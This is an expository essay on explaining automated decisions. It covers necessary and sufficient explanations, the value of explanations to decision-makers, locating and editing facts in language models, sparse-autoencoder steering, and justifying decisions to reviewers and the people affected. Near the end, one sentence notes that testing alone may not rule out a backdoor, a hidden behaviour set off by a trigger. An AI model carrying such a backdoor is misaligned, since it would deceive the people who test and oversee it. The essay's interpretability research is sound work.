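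In another experiment, closer to what an engineer would want, the task was to find a scene as similar as possible to the original in which the car did not fail in the same way. Yaacov and colleagues used a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with making random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the car's behaviour from past runs.

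With 400 runs in LiteRacer, their method and random search both succeeded every time, so necessary explanations did not affect whether a search succeeded there, but they did make the changes smaller. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for their method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. In MetaDrive their method also had the highest success rate in every setting, though it sometimes failed. It took about as long as random search, and DeCaF was slower.

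This is good evidence that necessary explanations help people find small changes that avoid a failure. But those changes were to the scene, and an engineer can't decide where obstacles will stand on a real road. Moving them in a simulator does not repair the network that steered into them. The sufficient explanation may be more useful for the repair, because the engineer can vary everything else in the scene to produce many more crashes of the same kind and test a new version on them.

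Being able to reproduce or avoid an outcome is a form of control, but it doesn't show whether the outcome was acceptable. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 guarantee the crash in the simulator, but no reviewer would accept them as an excuse for it.

### How the two kinds determine each other

Yaacov and colleagues say that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that each kind can be calculated from the other. Both claims are correct and only seem to conflict, since they are about different things.

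The theorem uses hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it does the same. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the necessary explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient explanations, and vice versa. In the loan case, the sufficient explanations are {D, H} and {D, S}. D belongs to both, so {D} is a minimal hitting set. The only other one takes H from the first and S from the second, so the necessary explanations are {D} and {H, S}. Applying the same procedure to these two sets gives back {D, H} and {D, S}.

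Reversing the refusal requires changing at least one fact in every sufficient explanation, because any explanation left intact would guarantee refusal by itself. Every necessary explanation must therefore include at least one fact from each sufficient one. Conversely, if a set includes at least one fact from each sufficient explanation, the facts outside the set do not contain a whole sufficient explanation. They therefore cannot guarantee refusal, so some change to the facts in the set will reverse it.

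Ignatiev and colleagues based their proof on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. They start from a contradiction: these facts are true of the applicant and the rule applies, yet the bank does not refuse. A minimal group of facts that preserves the contradiction is a sufficient explanation, and a minimal group whose removal eliminates it is a necessary one.

The theorem concerns the complete collection of each kind. Suppose an engineer knows only that {D, H} is a sufficient explanation for an applicant with all three facts. That is compatible with several rules:

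- If the rule is "D and H", the necessary explanations are {D} and {H}, so lowering the debt is enough.
- If the rule is "D and (H or S)", they are {D} and {H, S}, so lowering the debt is not enough.
- If the rule is "(D and H) or S", they are {D, S} and {H, S}, so even removing the default is not enough.

A single explanation thus leaves the answer open, as Yaacov and colleagues say, although the complete list settles it.

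A complete list of explanations may be impractical to produce. For example, a rule might have ten pairs of warning signs and refuse anyone who shows at least one sign from every pair. An applicant who shows all twenty signs has only ten necessary explanations, one for each pair, because removing both signs in any one pair is enough for approval. The same applicant has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sufficient explanations, since each consists of one sign from every pair. That is more than reviewers could read or would have reason to read.

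A formula can be much shorter than the list. Darwiche and Hirth define the "complete reason" for a decision as all its sufficient explanations joined by "or". For the refused applicant this is "(D and H) or (D and S)", which reduces to "D and (H or S)". If the classifier is already a suitable type of logical circuit, a computer can construct the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many explanations it contains. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) adds that this formula shows the sufficient explanations when written as alternatives joined by "or", and the necessary ones when written as requirements joined by "and". One formula can therefore answer both questions, though it is closer to a description of the rule than to the sentence or two that people usually mean by an explanation.

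The theorem also depends on how one defines "sufficient". Ignatiev and colleagues require the facts in a sufficient explanation to guarantee the outcome for all possible values of the other facts. Yaacov and colleagues test only the case where all the other obstacles are absent. The two definitions agree if the outcome is monotone, meaning that once some of the actual facts are enough to produce it, adding more of them never undoes it. The loan rule is monotone, but a crash may not be.

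Suppose a car hits obstacle A when A is alone on the track. Obstacle B makes the car swerve early and miss A, but obstacle C cancels the swerve, so the car crashes into A when all three are present. On an otherwise empty track, {A} is sufficient for the crash. In the full scene, {C} is necessary, because removing C makes the car swerve and miss A. These sets share no member, so the hitting-set relation fails. If a sufficient set must instead cause the crash whatever else is on the track, {A} is no longer sufficient, since B can prevent the crash. Assuming C does nothing when B is absent, the sufficient set becomes {A, C} and the relation holds again.

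Real classifiers behave like this too. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found that a few pixels from a photograph of a ladybird, with the rest blacked out, were enough for a neural network to classify it as a ladybird. When they restored at most 20 more pixels, the network classified it as a newt. Given the whole photograph, it classified it as a ladybird again. They proved that every sufficient explanation shares at least one element with every necessary one if the classifier is monotone, or if sufficiency is tested across all partial versions of the image. This overlap is not guaranteed when sufficiency is tested only once on an ordinary image classifier.

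In the obstacle scene, if {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} were the only sufficient explanations and the crash were monotone, removing obstacle 5 alone would prevent the crash. An engineer shouldn't rely on that without running the simulation, because either assumption could be false for a car that can swerve.

Kelly and Chockler also look for sets that pass both tests, which they call complete explanations. Such a set reproduces the outcome by itself, and removing it changes the outcome. In the loan case, {D, H} is complete because it guarantees refusal and an applicant with neither problem would get the loan. But the set is minimal only for the two tests together. Someone who used it as a guide to changing the outcome would pay off the debt unnecessarily, because only the default had to change.

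For images, the sets can become very large. With Kelly and Chockler's tool, the pixels sufficient for the classification made up about 4 per cent of the image on average, while a complete explanation that also reproduced the network's original confidence needed about 53 per cent. They also proved that all these explanations are hard to compute exactly, so their tool, like the search that Yaacov and colleagues use, approximates some of the steps.

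### What an explanation is worth to its reader

Logic settles which conclusions follow from an explanation, but not how much better anyone's decisions become. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure that improvement. They imagine someone who must choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world s, and who will receive a score u(a, s). Before choosing, this person sees a signal V, which could be an explanation, a prediction or any other information. An ideal decision-maker, who knows how signals and states go together, can expect these scores:

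- R_V = E[max over a of E(u(a, s) | V)], with the signal
- R_0 = max over a of E[u(a, s)], without it

The outer average in the first line is over the signals that might arrive. The value of the signal is R_V − R_0.

One of their examples is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while doing nothing scores, say, 0.5. If 40 per cent of patients have the disease, a physician with no other information does best by doing nothing, and scores 0.5. A signal that showed with certainty who had the disease would raise the average score to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so it would be worth 0.2. If a biopsy were the better choice whatever the signal showed, the signal would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

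Guo and colleagues also apply the scheme to engineering and auditing. When a developer debugs a model, the action is to choose a revised model, and the score is that model's accuracy on new cases. When a researcher audits a model, the action is to name the bias in its training data, and the score depends on naming the right one. Under this scheme, the same explanation can therefore be very valuable to the developer and have no value to the auditor.

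Their Proposition 1 is more surprising. An ideal decision-maker who already has the input features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The proof relies on such an explanation being a function of the features and the prediction. Anyone who has those could work out the explanation, so it adds no information about the state. It also can't harm an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it.

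The proposition shows why better explanations of the same kind would not solve the problem with the faulty loan system. The system records the same features and issues the same refusal for an applicant whose credit history is actually short and for one whose file is missing, so any explanation that a program computes from those features and that refusal will also be the same. To tell the two applicants apart, an engineer or officer needs information from outside that calculation, such as an entry in the decision record that the file was missing. That entry would be more useful to an ideal reader than any number of feature attributions.

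Real readers, unlike ideal ones, may not know how the model works or have time to study every feature, so an explanation can direct them to information they would otherwise miss. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such explanations is assuming that readers do not already make the best use of the information they have. Experiments are needed to test whether the explanations then help.

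The results so far are mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Guo and colleagues cite this last result but mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

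Most of that evidence concerns older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, because experiments with and without explanations may differ in their tasks or participants.

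Feedback may account for some of the disagreement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse. If this holds up, explanations should help an engineer, who can test a repair and see the result, more than a complaints officer, who seldom finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

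Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows that the benefit of explanations depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with an AI prediction to help them. Adding a heatmap of the words that influenced the prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But a heatmap that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanation. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no kind of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, and argue that researchers could have predicted the result before running the study.

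### One report for two readers

We can use this measure to work out what happens when an engineer and a reviewer must rely on the same explanation of a decision. Let F be true if the system has a fault that needs repair, and J be true if the decision followed the rules. F and J are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The engineer judges F and the reviewer judges J. They see only the explanation, and each scores 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. Without an explanation, each can only guess and scores 0.5 on average.

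| What the explanation reports | Engineer | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| J alone | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Whether F and J are both true | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| F and J separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the fourth row needs calculation. A quarter of the time, both facts are true and the answer is "yes", so both readers judge correctly. Otherwise the answer is "no", which leaves three equally likely possibilities. F is false in two of them, so the engineer does best to say "no fault" and is right two-thirds of the time. The engineer's average accuracy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75. The reviewer's calculation is the same.

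That report is a compromise that does not raise the total, and no other report limited to one yes/no answer could raise it. Each answer leads the readers to one pair of judgements, so both readers can be right in at most two of the four equally likely combinations of F and J. In each of the other two, at most one reader is right. The best possible total is therefore (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5. The writer of so short an explanation can choose which reader is wrong more often, or split the errors between them, but cannot eliminate the errors.

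Guo and colleagues use a standard from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one signal is more informative than another only if it is at least as good for every possible decision. By that standard, reporting both facts is more informative than the report in any other row. The first two reports, F alone and J alone, cannot be ranked, because each is better for one of the readers. Someone who claims that one explanation is better than another, without saying for whom, has probably assumed a particular reader.

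The example assumes that readers believe the report and that nobody chooses its content to influence the reviewer. It also assumes that the engineer can ignore the extra fact, J, without effort. A longer explanation takes real people more time to read and may distract them, so the advantage of reporting everything is probably smaller than the table shows.

The conflict disappears when each fact determines the other, because one short explanation can then serve control and justification equally well. Suppose decisions break the rules exactly when the system has a fault. F and J then always have opposite values, and a report of either one gives both readers a perfect score. The same is true if F and J always have the same value.

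The faulty loan system comes close to this. Let F now mean that a particular refusal carried the fault, and J that it was correct on the true facts. With no report, a reviewer who always answers "correct" is right about 850 of the 1,000 refusals, and an engineer who always answers "no fault" is right about 800. If the bank reports only F, the engineer is right every time. The reviewer does best by treating every faulty case as a wrong refusal, and is right about 950 times. If the bank reports only J, the reviewer is right every time and the engineer is right about 950 times. In both cases, the errors are the 50 refusals that carried the fault but were correct.

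## Explaining a neural network's output and changing its behaviour

A programmer had written the step that mishandled missing credit files in the loan system, so an engineer who found the fault could rewrite that step. A neural network has no such step to rewrite. It passes its input through layers, each of which uses weights learned in training to turn one list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, differ from input to input. An engineer can read all of them and still not know which ones produced an output. Researchers find out by changing some activations and observing the effect on the output. This gives a causal explanation, which might also show an engineer how to change the next output.

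Most recent work on this question concerns language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

### Locating and editing a stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The right answer is "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

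1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model then usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

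If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation must have carried information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store facts.

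They tested this by editing the weights, with a method they called ROME. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations that enter the matrix. The average is the key, k*.
2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but disturbs its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible.
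3. It replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, which returns v* for k*. Here C summarises the keys that the model commonly uses, so that the edit interferes little with other facts, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the value that W returned before.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But success at changing an answer was weak evidence that the researchers had found where the model stores facts, because ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer (further training on the new answer) reached 99.6 per cent on the same measure.

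### Location as a guide to intervention

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the probability lost to noise returned when they restored that layer. In one of their examples, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer had raised it to 0.4, that layer's tracing effect would have been (0.4 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 43 per cent.

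They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer, and scored the edit by how far it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, although they should have been if causal tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, they were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

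Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held when they tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. In Guo and colleagues' value-of-information terms, knowing the location had almost no value to an engineer choosing a layer to edit.

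Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact, but not where an edit will have the most effect. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so an edit in one layer can override information stored in another.

Their experiment used short factual sentences and models that are now old. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap in newer models and in a task closer to debugging. They collected solutions to mathematical problems from five language models. Each solution had one wrong sign but otherwise correct arithmetic. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus and so gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83.

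At each layer, the researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured the sign the model was about to write. In 70 to 100 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and the task, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the network. They tried to reverse wrong minus signs by subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations at the layers that contributed most. On new cases, this reversed 13 of 14 integration errors by Llama-3.3-70B, but only about 4 per cent of Phi-4's errors, although those were the most sharply localised. Subtracting a random direction of the same size reversed 1 case out of 923, so the successes depended on the direction.

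In Phi-4, about fifteen layers contribute to the sign and together favour it by a wide margin, so intervening on a few of them changes little. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a general rule that layers which push towards a minus regardless of the right answer are easy to counteract, while layers which amplify a sign already chosen are hard to counteract. This rule fits their own results badly, because Llama, which they classify as a pure amplifier, was among the easiest models to steer.

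At the same strength, the intervention also reversed 131 of 138 minus signs that Llama had correctly written in determinants. The direction represented minus signs rather than mistakes, so an engineer who left the intervention on would create many errors while removing others.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares ways of forecasting what an intervention will do to a model. It finds that the location of the information adds little to the forecast, and that the model's response to a weak version of the intervention predicts its response to a stronger one far better. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), the mechanisms behind a task also shift during further training, so a map made beforehand is a poor guide to which weights to update. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends using localisation only as a starting point, because a component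 with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism.

### Labelled features and steering

Location is only one kind of explanation. An engineer might do better knowing what a network's activations represent, but a single number in them often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts the activations x into a much longer list a, and then reconstructs them from it:

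- a = σ(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ sets weak responses to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is called a feature. To label a feature, another language model or, less often, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active. A feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge might be labelled "Golden Gate Bridge".

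Each feature also has a direction w, its column in W₂. Researchers can steer the model by replacing x with x + αw as it generates text, where α sets the strength. If the label is a good explanation of what the feature does, the model should then start writing about bridges.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler methods, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One alternative, difference in means, gets its direction by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Another, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept from the activations. Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept.

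Another language model gave each steered text three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

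| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the network express it. Using labelled texts to choose better autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Prompting gave the most control, without explaining anything about the network's internals. It has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but an engineer who only wants the result has no reason to discount prompting's success on that account.

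Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace part of the problem to how researchers choose features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce certain words. To identify output features, they amplify a feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether the expected words become more probable.

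One feature in the study responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another feature hardly responds to words about hair in the input, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features that respond strongly to particular inputs are common in early layers, while features that steer the output coherently are common in late ones, and few features do both. A label based on the texts that activate a feature can therefore be accurate and still give the wrong idea of what amplifying it will do.

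Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with little effect on the output makes steering two to three times better than in AxBench. However, their repetition of the AxBench test scored higher than the original even before filtering. The strictest filter raised that score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, but it also removed the concepts whose features it discarded. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

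Better labels seem to help as well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but worse than prompting. To their surprise, leaving out Arad's test of output effects made little difference, so a carefully matched label may sometimes be enough. They still describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

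Across whole autoencoders, interpretability has a weak positive correlation with usefulness for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. Selecting features by their statistical association with a behaviour has similar limits, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026).

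The gap matters most when the aim is to correct errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144. Yet a linear probe on its activations ranked a randomly chosen urgent case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time.

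Basu and colleagues then tried to use what they had found inside the model to correct the 79 missed cases. A sparse autoencoder produced 3,695 features associated with urgent cases, but amplifying the top 20 changed no answers. The most successful method added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed cases. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 but caused the model to miss 4 cases it had previously caught.

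These results probably make the methods look worse than they are. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the study's own cases, and it was not very sparse, averaging 1,455 active features per token. They also counted an answer as correct only if it contained certain keywords, and a better way of reading the answers raised the share of urgent cases detected from 45 to 73 per cent. They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which still seems sensible because an alarm requires only detection.

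### Misleading cues and training data

Such an alarm might do worse in a clinic where all the messages are real, because some of the probe's score of 0.982 could come from detecting style rather than urgency. A doctor wrote 200 of the descriptions for the study, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real messages about patients, and only 12 of those were urgent. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had made up the case would therefore score about 0.83.

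Engineers often hope that explanations will reveal when a network relies on misleading cues. Suppose a network has learned to recognise skin cancer partly from the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. It will do well on test photographs from the same clinics but badly on photographs from places where doctors don't use rulers. A feature attribution that highlighted the ruler would expose the problem.

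To measure how often this works, researchers plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what the explanation should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the attribution methods they tested could reveal that an image classifier relied on the background, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. People who used the attributions also failed to pick out the defective models, and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and colleagues, examined cues that the person checking does not know about in advance. The methods did poorly, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, and sometimes indicated that a network relied on a cue when it did not. This is a serious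 limitation, because an engineer who already suspects the rulers can test that without an explanation, by covering them up and seeing whether the predictions change.

An engineer who has confirmed a cue still needs to know how the network picked it up. Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to an output. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the network's error on a case would change if one of its n training examples had been missing, without training the network again:

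change in error ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹h

Here g measures how the error on the case responds to small changes in the weights, h measures the same for the training example, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights. A negative result means the network would have done better on the case without the example.

Developers can act directly on this kind of explanation by correcting or removing the example and retraining. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists several successes. Koh and Liang used influence functions in 2017 to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to select demonstrations for training robots, and achieved the best results to date with a third of the original data. Influence functions give only an approximation, and they assume that training has reached a minimum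 of the error, which is often untrue of large networks. Testing an estimate properly therefore requires retraining without the example.

Few researchers work on data attribution, however. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 2 per cent dealt with data attribution, compared with 31 per cent for concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders.

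### Repair without explanation

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at a range of organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most explanations in use went to machine learning engineers debugging models, rather than to the people affected by the models' outputs.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners is consistent with this. Eighteen had wanted explanations for debugging and only three for complying with regulations. Twenty-six found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not checked its faithfulness or just assumed it. The sample is small and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, so the survey is better evidence of how enthusiasts work than of how widely explanations are used.

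In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, which they can often reach without it. They can check whether a classifier is reliable by testing it on cases with known answers, and whether it discriminates by comparing its results for different groups and examining its training data. An engineer can then retrain the classifier and test it again without finding out how it works inside.

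The steering results support this argument, because prompting and fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour more successfully than most methods based on their internals. The best reply is that tests reveal only the failures that the test cases can trigger. If every test photograph of a cancer includes a ruler, high accuracy is weak evidence that the model recognises cancer, and an explanation that mentions the ruler can show the engineer which photographs to collect next. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that standard evaluations detect failures without identifying their causes, and that even a partial explanation can rule out some possible causes. They also doubt that testing alone could rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off only by a particular trigger.

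Krishnan's side can reply that Adebayo's experiments suggest explanations often fail to reveal a cue that nobody suspects. Orgad and colleagues concede that many methods still lack decisive evidence that they outperform the alternatives, and want researchers to routinely compare these methods with prompting and fine-tuning.

But explanations don't all have to be right to be useful to an engineer. Suppose one explanation in five points to a real fault, and checking each takes an hour. The engineer will find a fault every five hours on average, which may be much faster than searching without any lead. Testing rules out the four wrong explanations, so the engineer loses only the time spent checking them. Krishnan is right that reliability comes from testing for this purpose, but explanations can still make the testing more productive.

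### What a reviewer would still need

A reviewer who must judge one past decision needs the explanation of that decision to be right, and usually can't run a test afterwards that would expose a mistake.

Even a correct engineering explanation of an output doesn't include the standard for judging it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same layers write a model's correct and incorrect signs in much the same way. They knew from mathematics, not from their account of those layers, that 323 was the wrong determinant. Similarly, someone reviewing a loan refusal has to judge it by the lending policy or the law.

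Repairing a model can also destroy evidence about its earlier decisions. Once an engineer edits or retrains the model, experiments on the new version no longer reliably show what produced an earlier output. The engineer has much less use for the old version once it is no longer running, but a reviewer needs the organisation to have kept it and the decision record to identify it.

Suppose a clinic used Qwen to sort patients' messages and the model missed an emergency. In Basu's study, it failed to detect 27 per cent of the urgent cases, even when its answers were interpreted more generously. An engineer would want to know why it missed this one. A reviewer would also ask whether the clinic knew about the failure rate, who approved the system despite it, and whether a nurse was supposed to read the messages that the model marked as harmless.

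## Justifying a decision to the person it affects

The patient whose emergency the clinic missed may want the same answers as the reviewer, and so may an applicant whom the bank has refused. A full justification to either of these decision subjects has four parts:

- the rule that the organisation applied
- the reasons why that rule is acceptable
- the evidence that this person's case falls under it
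- the authority of whoever made the decision

A causal explanation rarely covers all four. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and two recent defaults. A feature attribution method starts from the model's average risk score, 0.4, and adds the contribution of each feature:

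0.4 + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The result is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. Even if every figure is right, the applicant doesn't learn who chose the cut-off or why anyone should accept it.

Tajouri and colleagues therefore separate explanation from justification, which they say must offer reasons that the person affected could find reasonable. In their sample justification, the bank cites a credit policy that protects applicants from risks they cannot bear, with an income threshold based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines. This gives the rule and the reasons for it, but an applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly would also need to see the evidence the bank used.

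A decision can rest on wrong evidence even when nobody disputes the rule. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose someone could claim benefits only in fortnights with an income below $500, and earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would assign them an income of $1,000 every fortnight and treat all their claims as overpayments, even though they were entitled to claim in the 13 fortnights without work.

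Authority is easy to overlook because people tend to ask what the software did. Vredenburgh notes that when US agencies propose a new rule, they publish the source of their authority along with their reasons. The equivalent for the loan would be a record of who approved the cut-off and who could make exceptions to it.

### University admissions in France

Tajouri and colleagues apply their distinction to Parcoursup, the platform French students have used since 2018 to apply for undergraduate places. Students list up to ten choices without ranking them, and an algorithm matches applicants with places. Each university sets its own criteria, and some assess applicants by hand while others use their own algorithms.

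Officials can describe this system truthfully and still do little to justify a rejection. The education ministry presents the matching algorithm as fairer and more advanced than its predecessor, but applicants wanted to know things like whether a particular course was a sensible choice for them. The designers regard the platform as fully lawful, and rejected applicants mostly don't dispute this. They object that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. Legality helps to establish the universities' authority, but these applicants are questioning whether the selection rule is acceptable. Praising the system's efficiency doesn't help either when families find it dehumanising.

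Tajouri and colleagues see more promise in dialogue. In one of their loan examples, the bank explains that, according to financial experts, applicants with more than two recent defaults are highly likely to default again. The applicant replies that a short illness caused the defaults and that every payment since has been on time. The bank concedes that the generalisation may not hold here and offers a review. This explanation does support a justification because it gives the reason behind the rule, so the applicant can argue that the reason doesn't apply.

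French universities rarely have time for such exchanges. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests a year, and many applicants get standardised replies. Some replies also conceal the real rule. Tajouri and colleagues cite interviews by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie in which the director of a master's programme in law admitted selecting by grades, which regulations prohibited. The platform for master's courses then recorded the level of rejected applicants as "satisfactory" and that of admitted applicants as "excellent".

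The case study interprets other people's interviews and surveys, so it cannot show that better justifications would have satisfied anyone. It also raises a problem with requiring a justification to convince its recipient. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can choose a convincing reason instead of the true one. For example, an employer that rejects everyone from outside an affluent neighbourhood might claim to be supporting the local economy. A disappointed student may also reject excellent reasons. It seems better to ask whether the person could reasonably accept the reasons if they knew all the facts.

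### The model or the single decision

Huang and Grote, who use "justification" for the defence of a whole model, contrast it with recourse and contestability.

| | Justification of a model's use | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it defensible to use this model? | What can I change to succeed next time? | Do I have grounds to demand that the bank revoke this decision? |
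| Who does the work | Developers and the organisation show that the model is reliable and fair | The decision subject follows advice | The decision subject looks for an error |
| Assumed relationship | The public relies on experts | Cooperative | Adversarial |

Someone who seeks recourse assumes the bank was right to refuse them, while someone who contests the refusal suspects an error, which the bank may prefer to keep hidden. For contestability, Huang and Grote require only enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so start a review, though overturning the decision may take more. Learning that the model was very uncertain about the case might be enough to start a review, even though that doesn't explain the decision.

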